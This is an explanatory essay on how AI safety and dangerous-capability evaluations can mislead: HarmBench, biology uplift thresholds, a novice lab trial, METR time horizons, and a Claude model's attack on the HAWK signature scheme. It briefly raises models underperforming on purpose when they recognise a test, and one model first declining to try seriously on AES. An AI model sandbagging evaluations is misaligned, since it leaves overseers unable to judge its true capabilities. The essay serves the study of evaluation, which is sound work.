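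P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

When fitted to four-fifths of the results, this formula gave the actual results in the remaining fifth a geometric average probability of about 63%. The best version with a single trait, which added a minimum chance of passing, reached about 72%. A version with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reached 77%.

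The audit therefore gives good evidence that HarmBench does not measure a single trait in these models, though it does not establish exactly which traits there are. About a quarter of the requests are for copyrighted text. If a model passed half of these and its developer then trained it to pass them all, its HarmBench score would rise by almost 13 percentage points, even if it remained just as willing to help with weapons. Separate scores for each type of request would show that only its handling of copyrighted text had improved.

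Stewart and colleagues had considered three other collections of harmful requests, but average pass rates of 92% to 94% left too little variation to compare the models. Such high scores do not show that the models are safe in other settings. In a small trial by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 worked on a simulated desktop with a spreadsheet and other programs. It helped with some kinds of misuse that it helped with much less often, or not at all, in text conversations. Opus 4.5 did much the same. Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training was probably less effective in that setting.

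Training on material close to a test can widen the gap between a model's score and its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This training resembled the test much less, yet the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. A good score is stronger evidence of a general change when the training was unlike the test. Developers who train on test-like cases need audits with different scenarios, and they have to keep those scenarios out of later training.

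## Consequences for dangerous-capability thresholds

Developers also test models for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and regulators set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Evaluators can't have a model help make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial tasks that need some of the same abilities. They then judge from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they are mistaken about the route the model took, they may conclude that it has crossed the threshold when it hasn't, or that it hasn't when it has.

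### From proxy tasks to a judgement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds for biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them High and Critical, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "tracked" level below a "critical" one. Anthropic calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
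| Anthropic | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | The model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
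| Google | The model's help creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | The model's help adds to the expected harm on a severe scale |

Google and OpenAI both consider uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Google's thresholds concern help to people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI compares the help novices get from a model with what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

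OpenAI reaches its judgement in four steps:

1. Specialists work out how a model could lead to severe harm and describe the ability it would need.
2. Evaluators run automated tests on proxies for that ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold.
3. If the results leave doubt, evaluators can carry out a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.
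4. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and advises OpenAI's leaders.

Evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best software available, because an attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to make the model perform better.

Google identifies "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and defines a critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn before a model reaches the critical level. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment, which Google accepts often involves subjective analysis.

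Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with two uplift trials, several automated tests, and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Only one of the automated tests concerned CB-2. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

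Evaluators can't easily check how well a proxy predicts performance on a dangerous task, because nobody should carry out the dangerous task to compare. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing proxies against other harmless tasks first. Researchers would rate tasks for similarity, and rely on a proxy only if it explained, for example, more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This is a modest standard, equal to a correlation of 0.5. The method also assumes that tasks that look similar to the researchers are similar for the model.

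### Four combinations of score and ability

| Result | No route works outside the test | Some route works outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The model used a shortcut, so the score overstates the danger | The danger is as serious as the score suggests, even if no person would use the route |
| Fail | The ability is absent, and the score is right | The test measured only a route that the model cannot follow, so the score understates the danger |

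If a model can pick the right answers on a multiple-choice biology exam without seeing the questions, it might pass the exam by a shortcut. That makes the exam poor evidence of how much biology the model knows, but it doesn't show that the model knows none.

Evaluators should not lower their estimate of a model's danger because it passed a test by an unintended route, if that route works. Suppose a model is asked, as a proxy task, for a way to grow a harmless virus, and it proposes a method that no virologist has used but that works in the laboratory. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would care only that the method worked.

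Failures are harder to interpret. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older models in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky questions. Those scores are weak evidence of what the models could do without the safeguards. A model that recognised the test might also underperform on purpose.

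Even a model that tries its best may fail a test only because the test assumes a human route. For example, a test of whether a model can teach a novice a laboratory technique would not detect that the model could operate the equipment itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes this possibility, and one of SecureBio's tests covers writing code for laboratory machines.

OpenAI's procedure gives the least scrutiny to this kind of mistake. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. The group can still ask for a deep dive, but it has less reason to after a low score. Google's method has a similar weakness, because a model could become dangerous in a way nobody foresaw. To reduce that risk, Google also reviews outside evaluations and reports of how people use its models after release.

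Developers can measure the outcome itself, so that the model's route doesn't matter. Google's first threshold for AI research is met when people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially, however the model helped. But developers then get a warning only after the change has begun, and they can't wait for that kind of evidence about biological attacks.

### Whether a strange route should excuse a dangerous score

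Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a dangerous model than about raising a false alarm. A simple calculation shows what this implies for a model that has passed a dangerous-capability test by a strange route. Let *p* be the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability, *M* the harm from leaving out safeguards it needs, and *F* the cost of safeguards it doesn't need. The safeguards are worth having if

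*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a model that passed the ordinary test and failed the control still had a 15% chance of using the intended route, which is too high to justify removing the safeguards. If a miss is only twice as bad, the cut-off is 33%, and 15% is low enough to justify removing them.

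A high score on a dangerous-capability test still counts if the model reached it by a strange route. To discount the score, an evaluator needs evidence that the route fails under realistic conditions and that the model has no other route that works. If missing a dangerous capability would do much more harm than a false alarm, even the model's failure on a control test is not enough to discount the score.

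The reply is that false alarms do harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Those false positives were individual requests, not whole models, but a developer that decides a model is dangerous will usually add similar filters, which also block legitimate researchers.

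False alarms can also weaken a threshold. If most new models cross it, it no longer shows which ones need the most care, and developers may be tempted to raise it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* classes both models it covers as High in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, although the update alone doesn't show that false alarms were the reason.

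Correcting the test is safer than moving the threshold. Google's framework allows for this. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google can change the alert threshold without moving the critical level. The argument for caution holds while that assessment is under way, but it weakens if evaluators never run the control experiments that could show a false alarm.

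Developers also differ in how they handle the remaining uncertainty. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, then announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a newer one. Anthropic, by contrast, judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Ruling out a danger requires much stronger evidence than judging whether it is likely.

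### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and see whether they do better than people without one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions plans for such studies in the laboratory, with novices attempting harmless proxy tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial.

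The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. All had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

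The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

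Written tests had led people to expect a large effect. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly because they scored well on such tests. Forecasters expected access to the models to more than double the share of people who completed the core tasks.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
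|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main result. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling.

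So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time.

Other results suggest some benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. More people in the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that a language model would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

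Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be alarming. Both intervals exclude a fivefold improvement, but neither excludes a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. The trial also doesn't clearly contradict an earlier and more worrying result. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that in Anthropic's own trial of May 2025, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. That figure is just inside the range of the combined estimate, although the two trials measured different things.

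### Why the written tests were a poor guide

A virologist who can explain why an experiment failed has usually learned how by running experiments, so a person's high score on a troubleshooting test is good evidence of practical skill. A model can learn the same answers from text, and even if they are correct, someone else has to do the lab work. A written test could therefore measure the model's knowledge accurately and still overstate what a novice could do with that knowledge.

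Hong and colleagues point out that experts write these tests in technical language. An expert knows what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, but a novice often can't do either. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

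The models also made mistakes in the DNA task, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies also test the model by itself, which would help separate the model's errors from novices' difficulty in using it.

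### Why the trial does not settle the matter for later models

Most participants worked with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

Some of the obstacles in the trial are more likely to last than others. A newer model may no longer give wrong DNA sequences, which could make one core task much easier, but better sequences would not improve a novice's manual skill. However, more people now know how to use models well, and software that connects a model to laboratory equipment, which the trial didn't test, could do some of the work that the novices had to do themselves.

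A new trial takes months, and developers release models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to forecast the uplift from a new model, *U*, from its scores on existing benchmarks, *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on:

*U* ≈ *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

Researchers would estimate the weights, *β*, from trials of older models, and run a new trial when the forecast was high or as an occasional check. This assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift stays the same. The forecast will be too high if newer models score higher because of shortcuts, and too low if a new model can help people in a way that no older model could. The second error is more dangerous because a low forecast gives nobody a reason to run the trial that would expose it.

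### Difficulty measured in human working time

METR's time horizons also depend on an assumption about routes. METR fits a curve in which a model succeeds less often on software tasks that take skilled people longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks and 10% of hundred-hour tasks.

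The formula treats tasks that take people equally long as equally hard for the model, which is reasonable only if the things that slow people down also slow the model down. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to find an error in a thousand pages of records, and also ten hours to diagnose an experiment that keeps failing. A model that reads quickly might find the error in minutes and never diagnose the experiment. If a test contains mostly tasks like finding the error, the horizon will be a misleading guide to how the model does on tasks like diagnosing the experiment.

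The time also depends on the route people took. If they missed a quick method, the task will look longer than it is, and a model that finds that method will seem to have completed a long task. Deng and colleagues found the same problem in search questions that designers thought would take many steps.

The time a job would take a human is a better measure of how much help a model gives. If a job would take an expert three weeks and a model does it reliably in an hour, a user no longer needs that expert time, whatever route the model took. This is close to what an uplift threshold is meant to measure. The model may still be unable to do other jobs that would take an expert three weeks.

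### An attack that two years of review had missed

If experts have tried to do something and failed, an evaluator may assume that a model will fail too. A case from July 2026 shows the risk of that assumption. AI helped uncover a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that digital information is authentic) meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK's designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review in two years.

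Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

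The model used a method that human cryptographers would recognize. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. A square grid, for example, has a symmetry because it looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, adds that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

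In the HAWK case, the model therefore completed a route that human experts already knew about. One of the model's agents had rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it until it succeeded. An evaluator who looked only for superhuman insight might have missed the danger, because persistence with familiar tools was enough.

The comparison between 60 hours and two years also needs care, because two years is how long the review lasted, not how many hours people worked on it, and the 60 hours involved several agents working at once. The model also worked with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For a threshold based on uplift, the researcher's lack of specialist knowledge makes the result more worrying.

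Anthropic's second result shows how easily an evaluator could have recorded a false failure. Anthropic asked the model to improve attacks on a weakened form of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. The model first concluded that there was nothing easy to find and would not seriously try, so its first attempt gave no sign of the ability it already had. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas and later sent a few more messages of encouragement, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

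Human review was a better guide for AES than for HAWK. Experts have studied AES for more than two decades, and the full cipher remains unbroken. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* says that too few people have worked on the mathematics behind newer schemes for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist. Two cases can't establish a rule, especially since Anthropic chose to publish its strongest results. But a long search by many experts is better evidence of difficulty than a short search by a few.

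Anyone can check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running it on a weakened version of the scheme, so the model could test its own ideas quickly. But checking a biological design usually takes laboratory work. The success with HAWK is therefore good evidence that models can find what experts have missed when ideas can be checked quickly, and weaker evidence about their ability to design new biological weapons.

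### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

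The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used the model on research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

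At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that the participants had in mind. This apparently large uplift comes from graders' estimates and participants' opinions. A comparison with a group that worked without the model, as in Hong's trial, would be stronger evidence.

The quality of the work supports the opposite conclusion. No report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only superficially relevant studies and overestimated how original small changes were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

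A human scientist who could do three weeks of such work in two days would probably have good judgement too. The model has the speed without comparable judgement, so the hours it saves are a poor guide to whether it could replace an expert. Its low feasibility scores are better evidence that it could not, at least by writing a research plan as a human expert would. The scores are weaker evidence about what a group could do if it supplied the judgement itself and used the model for everything else.

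Mowshowitz agrees that the model has probably not crossed CB-2, because it is only a modest improvement on the previous model. But he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He also expects someone to eventually work around these models' weaknesses, and doubts that the present tests would reveal this in advance. His doubt is reasonable, since the tests measure how well people do with the methods they know now.

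*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run larger trials with people and obtain independent assessments. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that when the evidence is incomplete, developers tend to decide that a model has not crossed the threshold. It proposes that they commit in advance to intermediate levels, each with its own response. It also notes that Anthropic introduced safeguards against both known and novel weapons for Mythos 5, even though the company judged that the model had crossed only CB-1. Because those safeguards don't depend on that judgement, an error in it would do less harm.

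Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's requires evaluators to establish how a model reached its score. Both require a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability, and OpenAI's advisers consider how sound the tests were, which could include evidence of a shortcut. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI also requires evaluators to overcome the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. OpenAI could apply the same rule whenever a test covers only the route a human would take.
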